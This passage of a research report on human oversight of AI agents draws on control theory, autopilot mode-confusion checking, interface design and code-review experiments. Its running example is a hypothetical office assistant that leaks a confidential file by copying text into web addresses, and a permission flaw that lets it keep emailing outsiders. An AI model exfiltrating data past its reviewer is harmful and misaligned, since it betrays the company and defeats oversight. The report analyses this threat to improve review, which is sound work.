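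Several researchers have since proved more useful versions of the theorem. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* covers regulators with imperfect knowledge. Wentworth's corrected version gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator summarizes some early information before learning which task it faces. It must decide as well as possible while storing as little as possible. If the possible tasks are so varied that any difference in its beliefs about the system would matter for at least one of them, the summary must contain everything the early information revealed about the system. A reviewer who might have to deal with anything is in roughly this position. If the tasks are few and known beforehand, a much smaller summary is enough.

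Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reach a similar result for agents that pursue goals made up of several steps. They show how to recover a model of the environment from such an agent's choices alone, by offering it pairs of goals and seeing which it goes for. If an action has probability P of leading to a certain result, the recovered estimate is wrong by at most

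√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle and δ is its maximum failure rate compared with a perfect agent. For a perfect agent that can handle 51 steps, an even chance comes out right to within 10 percentage points. If the result has a chance of only one in a thousand, the error can be more than six times that chance, so the agent could do well without knowing that the result was possible. Rare results are often the ones an overseer worries about, so good everyday performance is weak evidence that a reviewer understands them.

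Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent pursuing only immediate results does not necessarily learn a model. Their theorems assume a finite environment that the agent can observe fully. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, although randomness makes the recovered model less accurate.

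The internal model principle in control engineering is a more rigorous relative of the 1970 theorem. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, explains that, under certain conditions, a controller that perfectly cancels a type of disturbance must contain a copy of the process that generates it. The classical principle covers only linear systems. Ruffini proposes a broader version, in which a regulator does well if the system's output is much simpler to describe with the regulator on than with it off. If the difference is large, he argues, the regulator is very unlikely to contain little information about the system. His bound makes each pairing of a system with an uninformed regulator improbable, but there may be so many of these pairings that together they are quite likely. An off switch is one such uninformed regulator, since it can silence a very complicated machine while containing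 no information about how the machine works.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues accept that some models are trivial. They prove that, for deterministic systems, an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment that change consistently with what it senses. One of their examples is a doorstop. An observer can credit it with believing that the door is in an acceptable position, but this belief never changes because the doorstop has only one state. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with every clue.

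A reviewer who only has to switch the assistant off when an alarm sounds can use a simpler mental model than one who has to work out why customer records are leaking. None of these theorems implies that either reviewer needs a complete model. A designer also can't use them to determine which details a particular reviewer can safely ignore.

### An autopilot that surprised its crew

Researchers who study cockpits have a practical way to judge whether a simplified mental model is accurate enough. They look for "automation surprises", in which an automated system behaves differently from what its operator expects. Several fatal air crashes have involved problems of this kind. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes a method for finding such surprises before they happen.

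One example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in flight simulators. One crew had permission to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain entered that altitude, which turned on "altitude capture", the function that stops a climb at the chosen height. As the aircraft neared 5,000 feet, the autopilot automatically switched to a levelling-off mode and turned capture off, because the new mode would stop the climb. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This put the autopilot back into an ordinary climb with capture still off, so nothing would stop the aircraft at 5,000 feet. Passing that altitude, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet, in airspace that could have been assigned to another aircraft.

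The captain had a reasonable mental model, in which capture stays on until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude. That model leaves out the levelling-off mode, but on most flights this makes no difference.

### Searching for disagreement

Rushby represents both the autopilot and the pilot's mental model as state machines, each with a set of possible states and rules for how events move it from one state to another. No one can observe a pilot's mental model directly, so Rushby uses a plausible one that training materials might suggest. In a method called model checking, a computer program then runs the two machines side by side through every possible sequence of events and reports any point where they differ.

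The search is only possible because Rushby leaves almost everything out of his model of the autopilot, including speed and exact altitude. The model includes the mode (climbing at a set rate, climbing at a set airspeed, levelling off or holding altitude) and whether capture is on. The pilot can select any mode except levelling off, and can turn capture on or off with a button. The aircraft can also get near the chosen altitude or reach it.

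The mental model has one switch, for whether the pilot expects the climb to stop. The capture button flips it, and arriving at the altitude turns it off. The mental model matches the autopilot if the pilot expects the climb to stop exactly when the autopilot either has capture on or is levelling off. The program found this sequence in about a quarter of a second.

| Event | Autopilot's mode | Capture | Pilot expects a stop | Agreement |
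|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climbing at set rate | Off | No | Yes |
| Pilot presses capture button | Climbing at set rate | On | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | Off | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects a rate of climb | Climbing at set rate | Off | Yes | **No** |

In the third row, a pilot who believes that capture is still on is mistaken, but the mistake is harmless because the aircraft will stop anyway. After one more action, the same belief is dangerous. The pilot would get a quiz question about how the autopilot works wrong in both rows, whereas Rushby's test identifies only the dangerous mistake.

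### Faults in the proposed repair

Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already analysed the same case by hand and suggested a repair that would keep capture on while the aircraft levelled off and turn it off only when the autopilot began to hold an altitude. When Rushby made this change and ran the search again, he found a new disagreement. If the pilot turns capture on and then sets the autopilot to hold its current altitude, the repaired autopilot cancels capture, although the pilot still expects it to work when the climb resumes. Leveson and Palmer's own specification had the same problem. They had warned that their repair might have side effects but not reported this one.

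Rushby decided that holding an altitude should suspend capture instead of cancelling it. The next search found another fault. If the pilot turns capture on, and then presses the button again to cancel it after the aircraft has started to level off, capture goes off and the pilot expects the climb to continue, but the aircraft keeps levelling off. Rushby fixed this by making the autopilot ignore the button while the aircraft is levelling off.

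The search then found no disagreement in any of the seven states the combined system could reach. Levelling off now occurs only with capture on, and each of the other three modes can occur with capture on or off, which makes seven states in total. The pilot's single switch is enough to track them all.

Rushby also tried a forgetful pilot, by adding an event that flips the pilot's belief at any moment. The search found many disagreements. Those involving the pilot's own actions disappeared once Rushby added a light showing whether capture was on and had the pilot check it before acting. But even a good light would hardly have helped the captain in the simulator, who had a tenth of a second to notice the change. The repaired autopilot would have helped, because capture would still have been on.

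This evidence is only about descriptions. Rushby tested no pilots, and he says he doesn't know whether his state machine matches the real autopilot. He also notes that the method can't detect when a pilot fails to recall the right mental model or has too much else to attend to. The method is good at finding design flaws, but it provides much weaker evidence that people will operate the design safely.

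### What a display has to distinguish

Rushby starts with a mental model and checks it. Heymann and Degani (2007), in *Formal analysis and automatic generation of user interfaces*, start with the machine and the user's task, and work out the least information a user needs. Their first criterion is that an interface must be correct, which means that someone relying on the display and the manual can do the task. This rules out three kinds of mismatch between the machine and the picture its user has of it:

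- an error state, in which the user's picture shows one mode and the machine is in another;
- a restricting state, in which the user can trigger a change that the picture leaves out;
- an augmenting state, in which the picture offers a change that the machine will not make.

The last row of the autopilot table is an error state. A driver is in a restricting state if they don't know that a lever can also engage reverse, and in an augmenting state if they expect the lever to engage reverse when the machine has locked it out.

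Heymann and Degani apply their method to a vehicle transmission with eight internal states, grouped into low, medium and high modes. A display showing only the three modes fails, although it seems natural, because the driver needs five distinctions. The transmission below is invented but gives the same numbers. It changes gear automatically within each mode, and the driver moves between modes with a lever.

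| Gear | Push lever up | Pull lever down |
|---|---|---|
| Low 1 | Medium 1 | No effect |
| Low 2 | Medium 1 | No effect |
| Low 3 | High 1 | No effect |
| Medium 1 | High 1 | Low 1 |
| Medium 2 | High 1 | Low 3 |
| High 1 | No effect | Medium 2 |
| High 2 | No effect | Medium 2 |
| High 3 | No effect | Medium 2 |

When the display shows "low", pushing the lever up may lead to medium or high. A driver who had memorised the whole table still could not tell which, because the display looks the same in all three low gears. Training cannot fix this, because the driver lacks information about the machine's current state.

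To find out what the display must show, a designer can look for gears that are safe to merge. Two gears are compatible if they belong to the same mode and every lever movement takes them to the same gear or to compatible ones. Eight gears make 28 pairs, and 21 of these are incompatible because the gears belong to different modes. Of the seven pairs left, Low 3 is incompatible with Low 1 and with Low 2, because pushing the lever up from Low 3 leads to a different mode than pushing it up from either of them.

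Medium 1 and Medium 2 must also stay separate, because pulling the lever down leads from Medium 1 to Low 1 and from Medium 2 to Low 3, which the designer now knows to be incompatible. A driver who pulled the lever down and immediately pushed it up again would return to medium after starting in Medium 1 but end up in high after starting in Medium 2.

No other pair fails, so the designer can merge Low 1 with Low 2, and the three high gears with each other. That leaves five groups: Low 1–2, Low 3, Medium 1, Medium 2 and High. This simplified model keeps everything the driver's task requires. A driver who can see the current group can predict which mode any series of lever movements will lead to, apart from automatic gear changes along the way, which the display would show if they mattered.

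Changing the machine may be even better. If pushing the lever up from Low 3 led to Medium 2 instead of High 1, every lever movement would have a predictable effect on the mode, and the three-mode display would be correct. This would change only one entry in the table, and drivers would not have to learn two extra distinctions.

### When a system is too complex to operate

The size of the smallest adequate mental model can also serve as a measure of a system's complexity. Rushby suggests that if even this model needs many states, designers may consider the system too complex for people to operate reliably. The same would apply if the operator had to keep track of something like a stack, a list of unfinished tasks that must be handled in reverse order. This measure is more useful than counting a system's parts, because the operator of a machine with thousands of parts may need to make only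 a few distinctions.

Rushby doesn't say how many states are too many, which depends partly on the limits of human working memory. The number of states may also be a poor measure of difficulty. Ten independent, clearly labelled switches have 1,024 combinations, yet most people would find them easier to handle than the five groups of gears above, because they could think about each switch separately. The limit also depends on the task, since a driver who only wanted to know whether the vehicle was moving forward could ignore all the gears. Designers should therefore ask whether a system is too complex for a particular job, because one that is simple enough to switch off may be far too complex to supervise in detail.

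### Applying the test to AI agents

This test is hard to apply to an AI agent itself. Heymann and Degani's method assumes that the same action in the same state always leads to the same result. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so no display could make the office assistant's next step fully predictable. It may respond to the same request by searching the file store one day and the web the next.

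The number of states is an even bigger problem. An agent's state includes all the text in its context, and the number of possible texts is finite but far too large to search. Rushby recognises that many real systems are too large to search, and deals with this by leaving out detail. He can replace the exact altitude with "near" or "not near" because engineers wrote the autopilot's rules so that its mode changes depend only on that difference. Nobody wrote such rules for the assistant, and a single sentence in an email might change what it does next. A reviewer could divide its work into phases such as researching and drafting, but would have no guarantee that it behaved consistently within each phase.

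One way to deal with unpredictable behaviour is to allow for all of it. Rushby's pilot can press any button at any time, and the search covers every case. A designer could likewise assume that the assistant may use any of its tools at any moment. This assumption gives a reviewer almost no help in predicting what the assistant will do next, but it is much more useful for checking the permission layer, the software that controls which of the assistant's requests go through. In that check, the permission layer takes the place of the autopilot, and the assistant is another source of unpredictable events. The reviewer's mental model then only has to match the permission layer, which can be small, deterministic and written by people.

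Suppose the company blocks the assistant from emailing outsiders once it has opened a confidential file, but lets the reviewer approve exceptions. Each approval unblocks outside email until the end of the session, but the reviewer thinks it covers only one message. The assistant opens a confidential file, the reviewer approves a harmless message to a supplier, and the assistant sends it. The assistant can still email outsiders, but the reviewer believes that outside email is blocked again.

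This is an error state much like the captain's, and a model checker could find it using a handful of on/off variables, without an estimate of how likely the assistant was to send a second message. The company could then make each approval expire after one message, so that the software matched what the reviewer already believed. The other mismatches can occur here too. For example, a reviewer who expects the stop button to recall emails that the assistant has already sent is in an augmenting state.

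The method works less well as permissions become broader. If the assistant has a shell, the only relevant permission setting may be whether it can run programs, and the distinctions that matter are in what those programs do.

Even with narrow tools, agreement between the reviewer and the permission layer doesn't make the assistant safe. After the approval rule is corrected, a search would find no disagreement between the two about email, but the assistant could still leak the confidential file through a web address if neither one's description covered that route.

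## How much reviewers can hold in mind and what they miss

Suppose the office assistant leaks a confidential file by copying its text into web addresses, and the log records every step. The assistant opens the file near the top of the log and fetches some strangely long addresses several pages later. The IT reviewer reads the whole log and sees nothing wrong. The reviewer may have forgotten the file by the time the addresses appeared, may have remembered it but not known that an address can carry data, or may have been checking the sales figures and not thinking about leaks. A smaller action surface would mostly help the reviewer who forgot, while one who doesn't know that an address can carry data would miss the leak even in a two-line log.

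Psychologists have measured how much people can keep in mind at once, and software researchers have tested what people miss in code review, where a developer checks someone else's change to a program. Code review differs from overseeing an agent, but both involve finding something harmful in a large amount of ordinary work.

### Working memory and chunks

Working memory stores information briefly while a person is using it, as when a reader works out which earlier word a pronoun refers to. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the psychologist George Miller argued that it severely limits how much people can take in and remember. He was less sure about the number seven, and suspected that its recurrence in different experiments was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Nelson Cowan reviewed a wide range of later data in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*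 (2001) and supported a lower limit of three to five chunks.

*Which brain mechanism cannot count beyond four?* (2001), a commentary on Cowan's article, defines a chunk as a set of ideas that are strongly associated with each other and much more weakly with anything else. For someone who has heard of the FBI, the letters F, B and I are one chunk instead of three. Miller thought that people get around the limit on how much they can hold in mind largely by grouping and recoding information this way.

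Expertise lets reviewers fit more into each chunk they hold in mind. A newcomer reviewing the office assistant has to remember that it reads private files, reads strangers' emails and can send data out, and then has to notice that the combination is dangerous. A security engineer who knows Willison's "lethal trifecta" can remember all of this as one familiar problem.

Cognitive load is psychologists' term for the demands a task makes on the mind. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, trace one influential account to John Sweller, whose 1988 theory predicts that people learn better when they avoid extraneous load. This is roughly the effort that comes from how material is presented rather than from the material itself. A log that separates two related events by several pages adds extraneous load.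 Baum and colleagues also cite recordings of brain activity in which experienced programmers showed less load than beginners while reading code, as one would expect if experience produces bigger chunks.

### Why four chunks does not mean four tools

A reviewer may be able to manage an assistant more complicated than the office assistant, which has four tools, even though people can hold only about four chunks in mind. Cowan warns that capacity limits are useful only if researchers carefully describe the conditions in which they appear. A reviewer at a desk can scroll back, take notes or draw a table of sources and channels, so they don't need to keep every tool in mind. Cowan also raises the possibility that the limit on the number of chunks applies only to the focus of attention, while other kinds of temporary storage fade with time. If so, the several pages between the file and the addresses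 may matter more than the number of tools.

The number of tools is also a poor guide to how many facts a reviewer has to combine. A reviewer could remember twenty weather services as a single chunk ("it looks up the weather"), but a shell has too many uses to fit into one chunk, even though it is only one tool. To spot the leak in the log, the reviewer has to connect two events, the assistant opening the file and sending its text, whether the assistant has four tools or forty. Extra tools make it harder to know which two events to connect, and knowing this depends on the reviewer's knowledge as well as their memory.

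This research therefore does not support a rule limiting each agent to four tools. A company could learn more by asking, for each dangerous route, how many facts the reviewer would have to combine and how far apart those facts appear.

### How a security review works

Security engineers usually work through a system in steps rather than trying to hold all of it in mind, and they call the earlier steps "threat modelling". One important idea is the trust boundary, a line that data crosses when it passes between parties or components that trust each other to different degrees. A review of the office assistant might go like this.

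| Step | For the office assistant | What the reviewer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Set the scope | Four tools, the employee's account and the machine the assistant runs on | Everything that belongs to the system |
| Draw the data flows | Inbox and file store to assistant, assistant to email and web | Every route by which data comes in or goes out |
| Mark trust boundaries | Between the company and anyone who can send it an email or publish a web page | Who controls each side |
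| List threats | Someone outside reads a file, or gives the assistant instructions | The main kinds of harm |
| Inspect the code | The software that checks recipients and web addresses | A few selected parts, in detail |

An omission does the most damage in the first two steps. If the reviewer doesn't realise that web requests carry data out, the diagram has no arrow for them, so nobody marks a boundary on that route, lists threats to it or reads the code that should protect it.

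The later steps don't require the reviewer to understand the whole system. Once the reviewer has marked the web as untrusted, they can assume that any page might be hostile, without predicting what it will contain. To list threats, they can use a standard set of categories, such as the widely used STRIDE, which covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. These categories can help the reviewer ask the right questions about a system they know only in outline. The reviewer then inspects only the parts of the code they picked out in the earlier steps.

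So a security review needs a complete map of the routes in and out, which is far smaller than a list of everything the assistant could bring about. Some evidence suggests that an overview also helps with the detailed work. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes two eye-tracking studies in which people who spent longer reading through the code before studying individual lines tended to find defects sooner. This is only a correlation, and better programmers may do both.

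If the assistant has a shell, the map is easy to draw, but reviewers have much less to inspect, because the assistant may write the relevant code after the review ends.

### Defects spread across a change

Baum and colleagues tested whether reviewers with more working memory find more defects. Fifty people, 46 of them professional developers, each reviewed one small change and two larger ones to a text editor. For the small change, they saw 31 lines of code with three defects. For the larger ones, they saw 233 lines with ten defects and 490 lines with nine. Most participants then took a memory test that required remembering letters while doing arithmetic.

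Some of the defects were "delocalized", meaning that a reviewer had to combine information from different parts of the change to find them. For example, one function for moving a table column took the old position first and the new position second, but another part of the change called it with the positions reversed. Each part looked fine on its own. The leak in the assistant's log is similar, because opening a file and fetching a web page are each normal.

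People with better working memory found more of these scattered defects, but the correlation was a modest 0.24 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). For all other defects, it was practically zero. Finding scattered defects was more strongly associated with time spent reviewing (0.44) and with how often the person reviewed code at work (0.31). Baum and colleagues suggest that a good working memory may be necessary to do very well on scattered defects but isn't sufficient.

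These figures are based on only six scattered defects and the 45 people who took the memory test. Many of the 45 scored near the maximum, which may have hidden a stronger relationship. Even so, the result is some of the most direct evidence that reviewers miss things because they can't hold the relevant parts in mind at once, and it suggests that this explains a limited share of the misses.

The size of the change made a much bigger difference. Participants found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in the larger ones. Because some defects are easier to find than others, Baum and colleagues also compared defects of one type, the swapped positions. Reviewers caught the swap in the small change 76% of the time and two similar swaps in the 490-line change 32% to 40% of the time, depending on the swap and on whether they reviewed that change before or after the other large one.

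Baum and colleagues found no significant sign that the increase in size hurt reviewers with less working memory more than others, as it should have if the larger changes overloaded people's memories. They point out that people may have put in less effort or read faster. The average times fit that explanation, since reviewers spent roughly 16 seconds per line on the small change, 7 on the 233-line change and 3 on the 490-line change. Reviewers also always did the small change first, when they were fresh, and spent a third less time on the second large review than on the first.

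Companies therefore have good reason to give reviewers small pieces of work, although the experiment doesn't show that memory is why this helps. The cause is also uncertain when reviewers miss defects in the last files of a change. *First Come First Served* (2022) suggests that their attention may have declined, or that the earlier files may have used up their working memory.

### Recognising a vulnerability

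Reviewers can also miss flaws when they have all the relevant code in front of them. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application for security. The developers did fairly poorly. None found all seven known vulnerabilities, and those with more experience were not necessarily better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the apparent skill may have been a willingness to report anything suspicious. The misses are hard to blame on reviewers looking for the wrong kind of problem, because finding vulnerabilities was the whole task.

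Braz and colleagues compared a famous vulnerability with an obscure one. They asked 146 people, most of them software professionals, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays, without mentioning security. For 80 participants, the code allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types text that the database then runs as a command. This attack appears in textbooks and popular culture. For the other 66, the code let employees buy extra days off without checking that the number was positive, so an employee could buy minus five days and receive money instead of paying it.

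After the first review, Braz and colleagues told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

| Vulnerability | Reviewers | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Negative number of days | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

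The two versions of the code were almost the same length, and both vulnerabilities came from failing to check what the user typed in. The amount of code is therefore unlikely to explain why reviewers were at first three times as likely to find the SQL injection as the negative-number vulnerability. Many of those who found the SQL injection said that it was common and easy to notice. Understanding the negative-number attack takes no specialist knowledge, but the reviewer has to think of it.

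More than two-thirds of the reviewers given the negative-number vulnerability missed it even after a warning that something was wrong, which is more help than most reviewers get. Eight of them said they had mistaken another bug for the vulnerability, one that Braz and colleagues had planted to check effort. Others blamed inattention or a lack of knowledge. Among those who never found the SQL injection, the most common explanation was a lack of knowledge or experience.

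Someone reviewing an AI agent could be in an even worse position, because fewer of the dangerous patterns are in textbooks. A web address used to leak a file's contents is more like the negative number than the SQL injection, because it is simple once explained but easy to overlook until then.

### Telling reviewers to look for security problems

The warning in the 2021 experiment helped some people, and many of them said they had needed a reminder to think about security. It was hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the warning and how much from a second look. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Less is More* by randomly assigning 150 people to different instructions before a single review.

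Every participant reviewed the same 160 lines of code, which registered users on a website and contained two vulnerabilities. When a database error occurred, the program logged the user's email address and unencrypted password. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. Some participants received no special instructions. The others heard that the researchers were interested in security, and some of these also received a checklist, with either 22 items based on guidance from the security organisation OWASP or 7 items that were all relevant to this code.

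| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Focus on security, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Focus on security, with 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Asking people to focus on security raised their probability of finding a vulnerability from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times, which is a large effect for a short instruction. The paper's summary says it made them eight times as likely to find one, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of finding a vulnerability divided by the chance of missing it).

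Before the instruction, many reviewers could evidently have found these problems but weren't looking for them. Some said they had concentrated on the code's structure or readability, and three thought security was somebody else's job. Reviewers may often not be looking for security flaws in ordinary code review either. Braz and colleagues cite a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, in which only about 1% of reviewers' comments were about possible security flaws, although that figure also depends on how many flaws there were to discuss.

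The researchers detected no added benefit from the checklists, even though each had items for both vulnerabilities. A reminder to check the password protection probably didn't help participants who thought MD5 was safe, and one had judged it "a good choice". With around 40 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit. Checklists may work better for ordinary defects. In another University of Zurich study, reported in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, they made the search for errors more efficient.

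Braz and colleagues revealed the answers, then relied on participants' own explanations of why they had missed things. People can probably report accurately that they had never heard of a problem with MD5, but they may be much worse at noticing that they had forgotten an earlier line of code. The explanations could therefore understate failures of memory. The comparison between the groups doesn't have this weakness, because it depends on what people found.

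### Reviewing code that AI has written

Researchers disagree about whether people review code less carefully when they believe an AI system wrote it. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Ji and colleagues as reporting that developers trust AI-generated code too much, skip critical review and rate it as more secure than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested how labelling code as AI-generated, by itself, affects the way people review it. They had 32 practitioners from 20 organisations review four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file, and tracked their eye movements. Labels attributed some sections to a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them. People had actually written all the code before ChatGPT or GitHub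 Copilot came out. Each section carried a label for some participants but not for others, so the researchers could compare how people read the same code with and without one.

Participants spent longer looking at code with the AI label, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. However, the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, hardly changed. Twenty said they judged the labelled code by the same criteria as the rest, while twelve said they judged it differently, for example by paying more attention to its logic. Fourteen used the prompt in their review, some as a statement of what the code was supposed to do.

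Khojah and colleagues didn't measure how many defects people found, so it's unclear whether the extra time was useful. The participants also knew that a device was tracking their eyes, and a conspicuous label in a one-hour session could make people more careful than they would be after months of accepting AI-written code. The experiment makes it less plausible that people automatically relax when they see an AI label, but it doesn't refute the claim that they come to rely on AI too much in everyday work. Khojah and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to its tests when they thought a machine had written the code. That is sensible if the tests are good, but risky if the same agent wrote the code and the tests.

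### Matching the remedy to the miss

If the office assistant's reviewer missed the leak because they had forgotten about the file, a smaller action surface would help, since fewer tools would mean fewer events in the log and fewer ways for them to combine. The company could also keep the tools and change the log to show every web request next to the private files the assistant had opened beforehand. A program could also search for the connection, much as Li and colleagues did with their graph of agent skills.

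If the reviewer didn't know that addresses carry data, the company would need to train the reviewer, bring in a specialist or have software check the addresses. Removing tools would help only indirectly, by reducing how much a reviewer has to know, though this can still help a lot if the tool is a shell.

If the reviewer was only checking the sales figures, the easiest remedy is to ask them to look for leaks and give them time to do it. In the 2022 experiment, this kind of instruction cut the share of vulnerabilities that people missed from 88% to 46%. The code was the same, so its size alone can't explain the extra misses. But the participants reviewed vulnerable code once, immediately after reading the instruction. An agent's reviewer may read harmless logs or approve harmless actions for months, and a single instruction may not keep working that long.

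These causes overlap. Training lets people remember information in bigger chunks, so it also reduces the load on their memory. A reviewer who knows that addresses can carry data has a reason to remember which files the assistant opened. A smaller surface also leaves more time for each part. These experiments support small surfaces as one of several ways to reduce misses, but none varied how understandable the system was while keeping the reviewer's task the same.

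## Whether understanding a system helps people catch its errors

In several experiments, researchers gave everyone the same system with the same errors and varied only what people knew about it. People who learned more about how the system worked caught no more errors than the others, and sometimes fewer. But knowing how a system works is different from knowing what it can do, and a person reviewing an agent's work may need the second kind of knowledge much more.

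### A price model with a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. The model used either two facts about each apartment (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some participants saw its formula, and others saw only its answers. All versions gave the same answers for nearly every apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

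People can work out the two-input formula by hand. It adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000, so it prices an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet at $840,000. Because the formula leaves out bedrooms, it overprices apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. To test whether participants would correct this error, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the model priced at about $1.5 million.

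In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula were much better at predicting the model's answers, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations, so they understood the model better in at least one sense. But on ordinary apartments they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw only the eight-input model's answers, even though following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not.

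The table shows how this last result held up. The paper mostly reports test statistics, so the effect sizes in the table are approximate conversions into standard deviations.

| Experiment | People | What changed | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse by 0.2 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, closer to the US average | Worse by 0.3 |
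| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | About 400 | People no longer had to guess the model's answer | Worse by 0.4 |
| 4, with warning | About 400 | A message pointed out the unusual rooms | No significant difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for why people who saw the formula did worse. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's answer before giving their own, and those who knew the formula guessed a high figure and may have stuck to it. The fourth experiment removed this step, but people who saw the formula still did worse, so the early guess can't be the whole explanation. The other explanation is information overload, where the details of the model keep people from noticing that the apartment is strange. This fits the effect of the warning, which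 removed most or all of the difference.

"Overload" may be too strong a word for the effect of a formula with two inputs. Participants may have focused on the arithmetic instead of the apartment. Overload is more likely with the eight-input formula, since people who saw it made the least accurate estimates of ordinary apartments in the first two experiments.

People given any model estimated the price of a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment less accurately than people without one, even though having a model improved estimates for ordinary apartments.

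The formula was still very useful to the researchers, who could see that it put a high value on bathrooms and used this to find cases where it would fail. They had time, expertise and a reason to look for flaws, while the participants were members of the public with a dozen or so apartments to price. An engineer who studies the office assistant's tools before the company switches it on is in a similar position to the researchers, but a reviewer working through its logs is more like a participant.

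### Learning when a system fails

People can also learn when a system makes mistakes without learning why. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. They tested what makes this boundary easy to learn, using a game in which a simulated AI judges whether objects on an assembly line are defective.

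For each object, players could accept Marvin's judgement or press a button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct judgement earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers had made up the rule for defects at random, so players couldn't judge the objects themselves and could only do well by working out when to trust Marvin.

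In one version, Marvin always failed on small circles. One player learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and made most of their mistakes in the first 45 rounds before settling on the right rule. Overall, players earned more when a single condition such as "red and square" described Marvin's failures than when they had to learn two, and they earned less when the objects had more visible features.

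Players had the most trouble when Marvin's errors were unpredictable. When it failed 85% of the time on one kind of object and 15% of the time on everything else, only about half the players made the best choice, and they barely improved with practice. The payoffs may explain some of this, because accepting Marvin's judgement on the objects where it usually succeeded earned an average of only 1 cent, which gave players little reason to trust it.

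These players didn't need to know how Marvin worked, which supports the idea that a simplified mental model can be good enough if it contains the right distinctions. However, each condition had only 25 players, and Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't really trying. That may also have removed people who tried and failed to learn. Players also found out immediately whether they had been right, whereas the office assistant's reviewer might never hear about a leak they missed.

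If developers already know a system's weaknesses, users don't have to learn them through mistakes. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers tell users how well an AI performs on particular groups of cases. Agents are harder to describe this way because their failures may depend on a single sentence in an email. A description can also go out of date. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier finding that updating an AI to a more accurate version can make its users perform worse if the new version fails on cases where they had learned to trust the old one.

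The evidence is mixed on whether systems with fewer inputs are easier for people to judge. Bansal and colleagues found that extra features hurt, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw no strong effect of the number of inputs on how well people corrected large mistakes. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affected people's ability to pick the more accurate of two models. But an extra tool for an agent, unlike an extra input to a model, can add new kinds of harm as well as more to read.

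### Pilots, drivers and letter writers

Aviation research gives more support to the idea that operators need to understand their systems. In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods found that experienced airline pilots handled routine tasks well but had gaps in their knowledge of how the flight computer worked. These gaps showed mostly in unusual situations under time pressure, when pilots lost track of which mode was active or what it would do next. The captain who climbed past 5,000 feet made this kind of mistake.

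Such studies connect gaps in pilots' knowledge to failures, but they don't randomly assign some pilots to learn more than others. Pilots who know more may also be more experienced or more careful. The studies also can't separate what a pilot never learned from what the display didn't show.

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding about adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Drivers who understood its logic were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only how to operate the controls. Rismani and colleagues expected the same of AI writing assistants, and tested this with 48 people who had little experience with them.

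All participants watched a video on how to use the assistant, and for half of them the video also explained how the assistant generated its suggestions. They then had about 20 minutes to write a cover letter. The researchers had put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

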